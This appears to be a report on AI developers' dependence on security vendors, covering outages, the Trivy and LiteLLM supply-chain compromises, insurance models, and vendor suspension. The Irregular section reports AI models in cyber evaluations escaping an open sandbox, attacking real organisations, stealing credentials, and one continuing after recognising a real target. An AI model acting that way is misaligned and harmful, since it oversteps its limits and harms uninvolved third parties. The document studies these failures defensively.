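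The error was in an ordinary database query. On the newer proxy, the bot-scoring model never ran, so it could not have misjudged anything. Machine learning contributed indirectly, because a file was sent to the whole network every five minutes to keep the model's features fresh. On the older proxy, the fault would have looked to a customer like a sudden failure of the model. A monitor that tracked the distribution of scores would have detected thousands of identical zeros at once.

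Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as carefully as files from users and to add more switches to turn off individual features. It also said it would review how each proxy module fails.

### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

The third incident began with a theft and involved Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that the security company Aqua maintains. Trivy compares a program's components with lists of known flaws. It is a conventional scanner, not a learned model, and machine learning played no part in its failure, but the incident is relevant because an attacker used a security product to reach AI infrastructure.

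LiteLLM is an open-source model gateway that connects an organisation's software to more than 100 providers of language models. Hartman and Johnson (2026) explain in *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon* that a typical installation stores the access keys for every provider the organisation uses. They cite the security firm Wiz, which found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors.

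Developers commonly run Trivy every time they build their software, in the same pipeline that holds their publishing credentials. On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP used a compromised Aqua account to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's component for build pipelines, or 75 of 76 according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). Developers who specified a familiar version number therefore received the attackers' code, which copied credentials from the pipeline.

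LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the maintainers believe the compromise of their project began with the copy of Trivy that scanned their builds. According to Hartman and Johnson, the malicious scanner stole the token LiteLLM used to publish packages to PyPI, the public index from which Python developers download software. On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, bypassing the normal release process. The two versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from the machines that installed them.

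LiteLLM says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Hartman and Johnson say about three hours. SOCRadar (2026) reports that an August analysis found the exposure had begun before the 40-minute window. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) adds that the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. A link to a domain may mean only that the archive contained one of the company's credentials, not that anyone used it.

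CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the Trivy compromise to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. SOCRadar dates the entry to 26 March, a week after the attack on Trivy and two days after the one on LiteLLM. Removing the malicious software was not enough by then, because the attackers still held the stolen credentials. LiteLLM told users to replace every secret on affected machines. According to Cantina, a credential exposed through Trivy gave access to cloud data belonging to the European Commission.

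Attackers seem to have chosen these products for the access they have. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Kiran Raj of Endor Labs observes that scanners and gateways run in places likely to contain valuable secrets. Hartman and Johnson point out that the organisations that scanned every build were the most exposed. A project that never ran Trivy would have avoided this attack, but it would also have missed the flaws Trivy finds.

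### A second compromise of the same gateway

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the team moved releases to a private repository, signed its images and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish. Attackers still released a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM (2026) states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the package.

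The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's analysis of the cause. In May somebody put the master key to an experimental internal system in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. In October an attacker used that key to enter the system, which held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation. The system needed the token only to propose code changes.

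The attacker then obtained the tokens of two engineers. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed its rule about the office laptop so that any two engineers could release bug fixes every day. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it. Requiring two people to approve a release protects little if one intruder can steal both people's credentials. The signature did not reveal the attack either, because it confirmed which pipeline had built the package, and the attacker controlled that pipeline.

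The package was available for less than two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, although one organisation can download a package many times. Trivy was not involved in this second compromise, but the gateway was again a valuable target for the same reason, and a token with far more access than its task required again contributed to the compromise.

### Which safeguards would have worked

Four ordinary precautions might have prevented or limited these failures. The last column covers only the March attack on Trivy and LiteLLM.

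| Safeguard | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare | Trivy and LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout by the vendor | Would have limited the crash to the first group | Would have limited the outage, if it had covered the feature file | Little help, because the attackers controlled the release |
| Version pinning by the customer | Would have helped only if it covered content updates | Not available to customers | Would have blocked the altered labels and the new packages |
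| Narrower privileges | Outside the kernel, the fault would have stopped the agent and not the machine | Little help | Would have kept the publishing token away from the scanner |
| Tested bypass | Faster recovery | Would have kept much of the traffic flowing | No help in preventing the theft |

No single precaution would have stopped all three incidents. Releasing updates in stages suits accidental faults because the first machines to receive the update show symptoms. The CrowdStrike fault crashed machines almost at once, so a few test machines would have revealed it. Rarer faults require a larger first group: if an update crashes one machine in 100, the vendor needs about 300 machines for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

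The vendor also has to roll out the files it distributes in stages, as well as the changes that produce them. Cloudflare was introducing its database change gradually, but it sent the resulting file to its whole network at once. The gradual change made the fault harder to diagnose, because good and bad files alternated depending on which part of the database produced them. Testing one file before distributing the next would not have been safe either, because the next might have come from a different part.

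Staging is much weaker against a deliberate attack, because software that quietly copies credentials doesn't crash anything, so the first group to receive it may appear healthy. Customers can protect themselves by waiting for others to examine a release. A company that installed new packages only after 24 hours would have avoided both of LiteLLM's malicious releases. If every customer waited, waiting would help only if somebody inspected the packages in the meantime, and security researchers do inspect many of them.

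Version pinning fixes the exact version of a component so that it changes only when the customer decides. LiteLLM says its official Docker image was safe in March because it pinned its components. A contributor's account, HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), claims the project had not pinned Trivy in its own pipeline.

Pinning a component to a version number may not keep its code from changing. On GitHub, a version number can be a label that the owner, or an attacker using the owner's account, can move to different code. Hartman and Johnson therefore recommend pinning each pipeline component to the full hash of a specific commit, which identifies the code itself. Pinned software doesn't receive security fixes automatically, so somebody has to review new versions and update the pin. A customer can often pin a scanner's program while still accepting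 new data about known flaws, but the CrowdStrike outage shows that new data can also crash a program.

Least privilege means giving a tool only the access its task requires. Trivy needed to read LiteLLM's code and components, but it did not need the token for publishing the package. If the maintainers had scanned the code in one isolated job and published it from another, the malicious scanner could not have taken that token. An organisation that trains models can apply the same principle to its weights. For example, an agent that records which programs open the weight files doesn't need permission to read the files' contents.

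A detector that looks for unusual behaviour needs to observe a great deal of ordinary behaviour, so narrowing its view will cause it to miss attacks. Logs can also expose secrets that the tool itself handles properly. LiteLLM reported that, before a fix in March 2026, a customer's guardrail (a check that screens prompts or replies) could cause the gateway to write access keys in plain text to its logs, where administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

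A tested bypass keeps a service running when a security product fails. Cloudflare reduced the damage at 13:05 by routing two of its own services around the newer proxy, almost 90 minutes before it fixed the cause. Customers who could still change their routing might have sent visitors directly to their own servers, but without Cloudflare's protection. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for companies to ask afterwards, such as who approved emergency routing changes and whether anybody planned to reverse them.

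Attackers could also provoke a failure to trigger the bypass. A company that serves a language model might therefore prepare a reduced service that is open only to established customers, has lower usage limits, and keeps records for later screening. Staff must be able to switch to it even when the vendor's login page is down. They should rehearse the switch, since an untested fallback may depend on the same vendor in a way that nobody remembers.

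### The cost of slower updates

Dekker notes that CrowdStrike sometimes sent more than one update a day. Delaying updates can protect customers from a faulty one, but it could also let an intruder in.

The two risks can be compared with a simple model. Let q be the chance that an update is faulty and N the number of machines that would crash if it were. Let s be the share of machines in the first group. Staging then prevents an average of qN(1 − s) crashes per update. Let r be the number of intrusions an hour that the update would block across all the machines, d the average delay in hours, and k the cost of one intrusion measured in crashed machines. Waiting costs the equivalent of rdk crashes. Staging is worthwhile if

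qN(1 − s) > rdk

Suppose one update in 10,000 is faulty, a vendor protects 100,000 machines, the first group contains 1% of them, and staging delays the average machine by two hours. Staging then prevents about 9.9 crashes per update on average. If an intrusion does as much harm as 100 crashes, staging is worthwhile as long as the update would block fewer than one intrusion every 20 hours or so across all the machines. Many updates would probably qualify, but one that stopped a rapidly spreading worm would not.

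If those machines held model weights, an intrusion might do as much harm as 10,000 crashes. Updating immediately would then be better if the update blocked even one intrusion every 12 weeks. Nobody knows these quantities accurately, and the calculation leaves out the chance that an attacker wrote the update. It still shows that one schedule will rarely suit every machine. A company could reasonably send an urgent update at once to the machines that store its weights and in stages to its training nodes.

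The delay can also be short when the vendor monitors the first group automatically. Cloudflare's test detected the outage three minutes after customers first saw errors. Holding each feature file on a few servers for five minutes might have been enough, and would have given bot operators only five extra minutes. A 24-hour delay is harder to justify for detection data, but is often acceptable for a new gateway version that fixes no urgent flaw.

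Pressure to act quickly can also make accidents more likely. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the first. Cloudflare traced it to changes it had made to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It sent one of those changes through a system that updated the whole network within seconds. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected sites whether or not they used React.

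Before LiteLLM's October compromise, the team had similarly relaxed its release rule to deliver fixes to customers every day, and the attacker exploited the weaker rule within the same week. An emergency procedure is safer if it keeps the controls on who may release software and shortens only the waiting time.

### Intruders who log in to the security product

An attacker who steals an administrator's account can log in to the security product's console and switch off detections, dismiss alerts or create another administrator. These are all intended functions of the product, so the attacker may not need a faulty update or a malicious release.

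*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar et al., 2026) describes a system that CrowdStrike built to detect this kind of misuse of its own platform. The system examines potentially harmful actions in the console, along with information about the user's browser, network address and employer, and about any open security investigations. A model scores how unusual each action is. Because a user can do something unusual for innocent reasons, a formula then combines that score with risk factors that CrowdStrike's investigators have ranked by seriousness.

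In a test on 28 known cases of misuse from a three-month period, the system caught 39%, compared with 4% for the existing high-priority rules, while sending investigators 30% fewer alerts. It also underwent a five-month trial on live data.

| | New system | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that investigators reviewed | 173 | 1,925 |
| Real cases among them | 23 | 71 |
| Precision | 13.3% | 3.7% |

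Investigators using the new system reviewed between seven and eight alerts for each real case, compared with 27 under the rules. The rules found three times as many cases in total but took far more work. The new system is a useful addition to the rules because 19 of the 23 cases it found had been missed by the high-priority rules.

The 39% figure is less certain. Drew and colleagues tuned the system's weights on the same historical cases they used to test it, so it may do worse on others. With only 28 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. The live trial avoided the overlap but could not show how many cases the system missed. CrowdStrike also evaluated its own system, so the evaluation lacked the independence an audit requires. Even in the historical test, the system missed 17 of the 28 known cases.

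Customers therefore need their own controls on the console. A company protecting model weights could require two people to approve any change that disables detection on the weight store, each using a separate hardware key that a thief can't copy from a log. It could also send a record of every console action to a system that the console's administrators can't edit. An intruder who turned off the detector would still leave a trace that someone outside the security team could find.

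## Arguments for and against relying on one security vendor

The outages and thefts described in the previous section spread so far because many organisations depended on the same supplier. "Vendor dependence" covers that situation and two others, and a company that reduces one kind can increase another.

Concentration within a company means that one organisation buys many layers of its defence from one supplier. Concentration across companies means that many organisations buy from the same supplier. Lock-in means that a customer stays with a supplier it would rather leave because changing would cost too much.

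Suppose three companies each need a detector for their machines, a log-in service and an email filter. At first, each company buys all three products from one vendor. Their advisers then recommend the best product in each category, and the companies follow the advice.

| Company | Suppliers before (machines, log-ins, email) | Suppliers after (machines, log-ins, email) |
|---|---|---|
| A | X, X, X | X, Y, Z |
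| B | Y, Y, Y | X, Y, Z |
| C | Z, Z, Z | X, Y, Z |

Each company now has three security vendors instead of one, so it depends less on any single vendor. But vendor X used to protect machines at one company and now protects machines at all three, so a faulty update to its detector could crash machines at all three companies at once.

Whether company A is safer with three vendors than with one depends on how the products fail. Suppose each vendor has an outage on 1% of days, independently of the others. If the products fail open and one working layer is enough to stop an intruder, A is undefended on 1% of days with one vendor and on about one day in a million with three. If the products fail closed and any one of them can stop work, A loses work on 1% of days with one vendor and on about 3% with three.

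A customer can be locked in whether it uses one security vendor or several, since its old logs, custom rules and staff training may work with only one product. Lock-in matters most after a failure, because it determines how long the customer keeps using a vendor it no longer trusts.

### The monoculture argument

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against many companies relying on the same vendor. Seven security specialists wrote the paper about Microsoft Windows, and a trade group of Microsoft's competitors published it. In *Monoculture on the Potomac* (2003), the technology writer Udell agreed that the Windows monoculture was a security risk but found both the paper and the press coverage unsatisfactory. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) reports that Geer's employer, a supplier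 to Microsoft, fired him for publishing the paper. If so, dependence on a large vendor can also discourage people from criticising it.

The argument against relying on one vendor has four premises: organizations that use the same software share its flaws, something can trigger those flaws everywhere at once, simultaneous losses cost more than the same losses spread over time, and buyers do not bear the whole cost.

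The evidence for shared flaws began with market share. Geer and colleagues cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman later borrowed a measure from ecology to describe such markets. If pᵢ is the share of machines that run system i, the effective number of systems is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

D is 4 when four systems are equally common, and it falls towards 1 as one of them becomes dominant. For desktop computers in June 2013, D was 1.39. Counting every version of Windows, Mac and Linux as a separate system raised it to 3.97, but versions of the same system share much of their code, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

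Using several brands can provide less diversity than it appears to. The Atlantic Council cites a flaw that researchers found in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit in July 2025, which exposed customers regardless of their cloud provider. Conversely, a single brand can provide some diversity, because software can rearrange itself in memory so that an attack written for one copy fails on another. Still, using different products does seem to reduce shared flaws. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman describe a study of 2,270 vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems over 18 years, which found large potential gains from combining several systems.

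Geer and colleagues cited two computer worms as evidence that a shared flaw can be triggered on many machines at once. Nimda could spread through any of five flaws, and Slammer used one for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. They argued that spare computers don't protect against such attacks, because a spare with the same flaw can be infected by the same worm. Slammer could be seen as a failure to install patches, which automatic updates have since made less common, but automatic updates can themselves trigger a fault everywhere. In the CrowdStrike outage, the vendor delivered the fault directly to its customers. The premise of simultaneous triggering is therefore stronger for today's security agents than it was for Windows in 2003, unless the vendor releases its updates in stages.

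The argument that relying on one vendor exposes many companies to the same flaw at once is weaker for espionage. A spy who discovers a flaw in a widely used product has good reason to exploit it quietly at one company, since using it everywhere would reveal it.

Simultaneous losses can cost more than separate ones because victims compete for the same repair staff and spare capacity and cannot help each other. But a single fault needs only one diagnosis and one fix, and a company may lose fewer customers if its competitors are also offline.

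A simple calculation shows how much better a shared vendor has to be. Suppose each of n companies, defending itself, suffers a failure with probability p in a year, at a cost of c. The expected annual cost is npc. A shared vendor fails with probability q and takes all n companies down, and the shortage of help multiplies each company's loss by m, so the expected cost is nqmc. Sharing is cheaper if

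q < p/m

If a company would fail on its own once in five years, and simultaneous failure triples each loss, a shared vendor must fail less than once in 15 years to be the better choice. A large vendor could plausibly be that much more reliable than a dentist's office, but perhaps not than a bank with its own security team. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) reports that Asensio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about cloud computing in finance. In their stylised model, outsourcing makes the whole system more resilient only if the cloud provider is significantly more resilient than the firms that use it.

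The last premise is that a company choosing the most popular vendor slightly increases the loss everyone would suffer at once, but the price it pays does not reflect this. Geer and colleagues called this a market failure and proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or critical industry. They wrote that such a rule would "moot monoculture risk", which seems too strong, because half of a country's hospital computers could still fail at the same time. For outages, the largest single share is more informative than the effective number of systems. A market in which one vendor holds 50% and ten others hold 5% each has an effective number of 6.3, but one bad update could still stop half the machines.

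Geer and colleagues also blamed lock-in for the monoculture, and wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces so that rivals could connect to them. But removing lock-in would not necessarily produce diversity. The 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2013 had an effective number of only 1.27 operating systems, lower than desktop computers, even though the dominant system was free and open source and no monopolist forced operators to choose it. This doesn't refute the premise about costs, since an operator who chooses freely can still ignore the risk to others.

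### How insurers model simultaneous losses

Insurers have a direct interest in estimating simultaneous losses because they have to pay for them. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, so it expects ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, it will receive more than 20 in a year about once in 670 years, and a modest reserve is enough. If all 1,000 clients depend on one vendor that fails once a century, the average is still ten claims a year, but all 1,000 claims in a century come in the same year.

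The European insurance regulator has named a cloud outage as one of the main scenarios for testing whether cyber insurers could survive. Lopez and Nkameni model it with two regimes. In the standard regime, clients suffer isolated interruptions, which premiums cover. In the stressed regime, one cloud provider fails for all its clients at once and for the same length of time. They assign no probability to the stressed regime because too few such events have happened to estimate it.

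Each client's loss in the model has up to three stages. The client loses a fixed amount a day until its backup plan starts, then a smaller daily amount until the provider recovers, and finally an amount that declines steadily to zero while the client returns to normal. For example, suppose an outage lasts four days and a client initially loses €2,700 a day. Its backup starts after 2.1 days and removes 60% of the loss, and the client takes another two days after the outage to return to normal. It loses about €8,800 in total, compared with €13,500 without a backup.

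Lopez and Nkameni applied the model to an invented portfolio of 5,000 small and medium-sized companies and five cloud providers. One client in five had no backup plan that could start in time to help, however long the outage. The average outage lasted two days, but the average backup took 2.1 days to start, and the results imply that only about 40% of the affected clients got one running before the outage ended. Many failures at security vendors last hours, so a backup plan that takes days to start gives little protection against them.

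To choose how much business to accept from clients of each provider, the insurer minimises

½w′Σw + λm′w

Here w lists the insurer's exposure to each provider, Σ describes how ordinary losses vary and move together, m is the loss per euro of exposure when a provider fails for everyone, and λ sets how much weight the insurer gives to catastrophes. The insurer must also reach a chosen level of expected profit.

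In most versions of the example, the insurer's largest exposure was to the provider most likely to fail, whose clients each had an 81% chance of an interruption in a year. Premiums in the model are proportional to expected losses, so the insurer collects more from clients of unreliable providers. An insurer that follows the model may protect itself from ruin without steering its clients towards safer providers.

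The catastrophe term is also a weak guide to concentration because it adds up the losses from each provider's failure. If every provider had the same value of m, the total would be the same whether the insurer spread its clients evenly or placed them all with one provider. Only the term for ordinary losses favors spreading clients out. An insurer worried about a single enormous failure should also limit the largest loss any one provider could cause.

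The same method would work for security products if insurers recorded which agent each client runs. They would have to record the cloud provider too, because two clients with different agents may still depend on the same data centre.

### How much a few vendors protect

The cloud market is highly concentrated. Lopez and Nkameni cite a report by the software company Flexera in which Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle together held more than 95% of the market in 2022. That figure is now old, and newer companies that rent out processors specifically for AI have since made the market less concentrated. However, the Atlantic Council warns that these companies may have less mature security than the large providers. A developer that moves to one of them to avoid the risk it shares with a large provider's other customers could take on a larger risk of its own.

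In content delivery, Cloudflare said in 2025 that about a fifth of all websites used its services in some form. In endpoint protection, a vendor's market share can understate the harm its failure would cause. Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage crashed less than 1% of all Windows machines, yet airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, because large organisations that others depend on had chosen the product. A market-share cap like the one Geer and colleagues proposed would not have affected a vendor with such a small share of machines.

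For AI infrastructure, the most useful figure would be the share of training and inference clusters that run each security agent. Developers have good reason to keep their choice of agent private, so an insurer or regulator would probably have to ask them in confidence which agent they use.

### The case for consolidation

Even Geer and colleagues conceded that security in 2003 was bad enough to make putting a single company in charge look attractive. The case for consolidation is stronger for a small AI company than for a national government, and one reason is staffing. Keeping one person watching alerts at all hours takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. A start-up with five security staff can cover that post, but it can't also employ specialists in four different products. Lohn notes that smaller organisations can't afford large teams or the most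 talented defenders, while large technology firms monitor their clients' systems, repair flaws and share information about attacks.

A single vendor can also combine evidence that would otherwise be split among separate products. An intruder might log in at a strange hour, start an unfamiliar program and copy a large file. Suppose each of these signs is 20 times as common in an attack as in harmless work. In the earlier network, with 20 attacks in a million events, any one sign raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 2,500, which is too low to justify an analyst's time. If the signs are independent, all three together raise it to about 14%. Combining them requires knowing that the account in one product, the machine in another and the network address in a third are connected.

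A company can get the same benefit by sending logs from several products to its own system, but it then has to build the connections and repair them whenever a vendor changes its log format. The three signs are also less independent than assumed, because an engineer working late on a model release may produce all of them in one evening.

Using separate vendors can leave gaps. If one vendor protects office laptops and another protects the cluster, each may assume that the other covers the gateway machine between them. A single vendor can also miss the gateway machine, but the customer then has only one vendor inventory to check against its own list of machines.

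A large vendor can protect thousands of customers soon after it discovers an attack on one of them. It can also repair software that runs on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything, which would have helped against the Slammer worm. But customers have trouble checking how quickly a vendor makes these repairs. The Atlantic Council reports that cloud providers do not fully disclose flaws that they can fix without any action by customers, and that Microsoft and Google have promised public identifiers only for critical ones. A small number of published flaws could therefore mean that a provider repairs flaws quickly or that it does not disclose them.

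Finally, a company with fewer suppliers can usually run fewer privileged agents. If each agent independently has a 2% chance of crashing the machine in a given year, running three raises the chance of a crash to almost 6%. If the three agents come from different vendors, an intruder could also gain deep access by stealing accounts from any one of them.

These arguments are plausible, but there is little independent evidence for them. Lohn's account is based on a review of published arguments, not a comparison of companies that consolidated with companies that didn't. Such a comparison would be difficult because companies that buy everything from one vendor also tend to differ from others in size, money and skill. The savings a vendor reports for its own customers don't solve this problem, since disappointed customers may have left.

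### What an AI developer should separate

Geer and colleagues worried most about ordinary computers at the edges of the network, whose owners had little skill. They thought defenders could concentrate on a few unique, valuable targets. A store of model weights is such a target, so their monoculture argument applies to it less directly. A thief needs to break into only one developer, and losses can be serious even if they are not simultaneous.

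For theft, the more urgent problem is therefore a single company's reliance on one supplier for several security functions. If the detector's supplier also provides the log-in service and the logs, an intruder with access to that supplier's console could also delete the record of the intrusion. The draft standard for the most secure laboratories avoids this kind of reliance for encryption by requiring devices from two suppliers.

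Attackers have more reason to target a security vendor when several AI developers use it. Breaking into the vendor may take no more effort when five developers use it than when one does, but the attacker could gain access to five sets of weights. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman make the same point about operating systems, where a large uniform market makes more sophisticated attacks worth the investment.

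A small developer could reasonably buy its detector, email filter and log-in service from one vendor and keep a copy of the logs, the emergency accounts and the backups elsewhere. In 2021 a fire destroyed a data centre belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud, and Lopez and Nkameni note that some customers also lost their backups, because OVHcloud had stored them in the same building. A developer with a large security team has less to gain from consolidation and more to lose, so it should probably keep more outside its main vendor.

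### Irregular and its customers

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered problems at a shared supplier, Irregular, which builds simulated networks where developers test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular sells an evaluation service rather than a detector, but developers rely on such tests when deciding which safeguards a model needs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a statement by OpenAI (2026) describe models that attacked real organisations during these tests. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* reports Meta's account, and Irregular, the supplier, gives its own account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

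| Account | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six test runs in three scenarios led to unauthorised access at three organisations | A misconfiguration, unknown to both companies, left internet access open |
| OpenAI | A model exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target | A misconfiguration allowed internet access |
| Meta, through eSecurity Planet | Muse Spark 1.1 breached an outside company | A configuration error by the testing firm allowed internet access |
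| Irregular | In a handful of runs, models used by several customers attacked a real domain | Internet access was on, and staff had not noticed that the fictional name matched a real domain |

The accounts agree that the shared supplier's test environment gave models internet access that the developers did not expect, which is how models from three developers could reach outside companies. They disagree about how many problems there were. Irregular attributes the public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single scenario, while Anthropic describes three scenarios. In the first, a model attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target; in the second, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran; and in the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*,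 the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents. Irregular has not published a total.

The open connection doesn't explain what the models did with it, since Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. The shared supplier also doesn't explain the other escapes that summer. eSecurity Planet groups the attack on Hugging Face with the Irregular cases, but OpenAI states that it was separate. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions by models from two developers in tests where it had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes those tests from the misconfigured one.

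It isn't clear that separate evaluators would have caused less harm. Three firms might have made three different mistakes, and each developer would have had to find its own evaluator's mistake. In this case, the shared supplier, Irregular, also passed the warning from one developer to another. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. However, the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, so the fault had existed for about three months before anyone found it.

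Part of the reason is that the attacks were rare. Anthropic found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts the rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. A reviewer who read 3,000 randomly chosen Anthropic runs would have had about a 12% chance of seeing one. Irregular says automated monitoring was also difficult, because models in these tests are supposed to behave like attackers, so ordinary detectors flag nearly everything they do. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been simpler, because it doesn't require interpreting the models' behaviour.

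The incidents also support the premise that buyers do not bear all of the harm. The organisations that the models attacked had not chosen Irregular or agreed to take part. One was a security company whose scanner installed the malicious package. The model then stole the company's credentials and used them to go further into its systems. Anthropic's account covers three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusion.

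### A vendor that guards its own model

A developer that sells a language model often sells or includes the classifiers that screen its prompts and replies. This is the strongest form of consolidation, since one company supplies both the system and the tool that monitors it. The arrangement has advantages because the developer can train the classifier on the model's failures, update the two together and see attacks on all its customers. An outside firm may have access only to the model's replies, and may learn about a new version only on the day of its release.

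The main difficulty is that the developer also judges how well its own safeguards work. Anthropic removed its usual classifiers and monitoring for the tests at Irregular to measure what the models could do without them. It says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. That may well be true, but the incidents are not evidence of it, because the safeguards were not running. Anthropic has been discussing a review in which METR, an independent evaluation organisation, would have access to all the transcripts. To test Anthropic's claim, a reviewer would have to rerun the scenarios in a sealed environment with the classifiers on.

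The developer's commercial interests can favor either a stricter or a more lenient guard. A serious misuse of the model would damage the developer's reputation, so it wants the guard to work. But each refusal of a harmless request annoys a paying customer, and the developer usually sets the threshold for refusal. A buyer worried about a rare, serious misuse may be willing to accept more false alarms than the developer's other customers would.

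In 2003, when Microsoft was developing hardware-backed "trusted computing", Geer and colleagues predicted that an email program might one day communicate only with Microsoft's servers, with security as the justification. An AI vendor could similarly make its guard work only with its own model, or withhold the records that a rival's guard would need. A customer can reduce that risk by keeping its own copies of prompts, replies and the guard's decisions in a format that other products can read.

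Those records also make an outside check possible. According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute's own security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days into its evaluation, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The monitoring did not depend on the developer's classifiers, which the institute had switched off. A customer that monitors network traffic around a model can notice some failures without knowing anything about the model or its guard. The customer still depends on the vendor for both the model and the guard, and would lose them on the same day if the vendor suspended its account.

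## Losing access to a vendor's security model

Loss of access means that a security product still works but the customer is no longer allowed to use it. The product's error rates don't change beforehand, so monitoring them gives no warning. A hosted model, which runs on the vendor's servers, stops returning results immediately, while an agent on the customer's own machines usually keeps running on its last update and gets less accurate over the following months.

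| Cause | Who decides | Usual notice |
|---|---|---|
| Government order or sanctions | The vendor's government or the customer's | From none to a few months |
| Commercial dispute | The vendor, or a company between vendor and customer | Whatever the contract provides |
| Insolvency | Creditors or a court | Days or weeks |
| Safety pause | The vendor, after finding a danger in its own model | Often none |
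| Restricted release | The vendor, which admits only selected customers | Most customers never had access |
| A safeguard that refuses the request | An automated classifier | None |
| Retirement of an old model | The vendor | Often several months |

A government can also act as a buyer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the US Department of Defense moved in February to cut off Anthropic and make its suppliers do the same. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the department, was nevertheless using an Anthropic model in April.

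Retirement is the most predictable cause, but it can still find a customer unprepared. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and several other models would shut down on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that requests to them will then return errors and that customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. Google instead redirects requests for some retired models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This avoids an outage, but a customer who missed the notice would be triaging alerts with a model it had never tested.

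### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved defenders could use it. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

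The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

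The letter did not give details of the security concern, so much of what is public about it comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards. The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

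Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome of these tests. It also argued that no provider can prevent every jailbreak, so the government's standard would stop all new releases. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the Amazon finding in graver terms, as information about how to conduct a cyberattack. Both descriptions could be accurate, since code that demonstrates a flaw can help both a programmer repairing it and an intruder.

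On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks. The restored product behaved differently for customers, because the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

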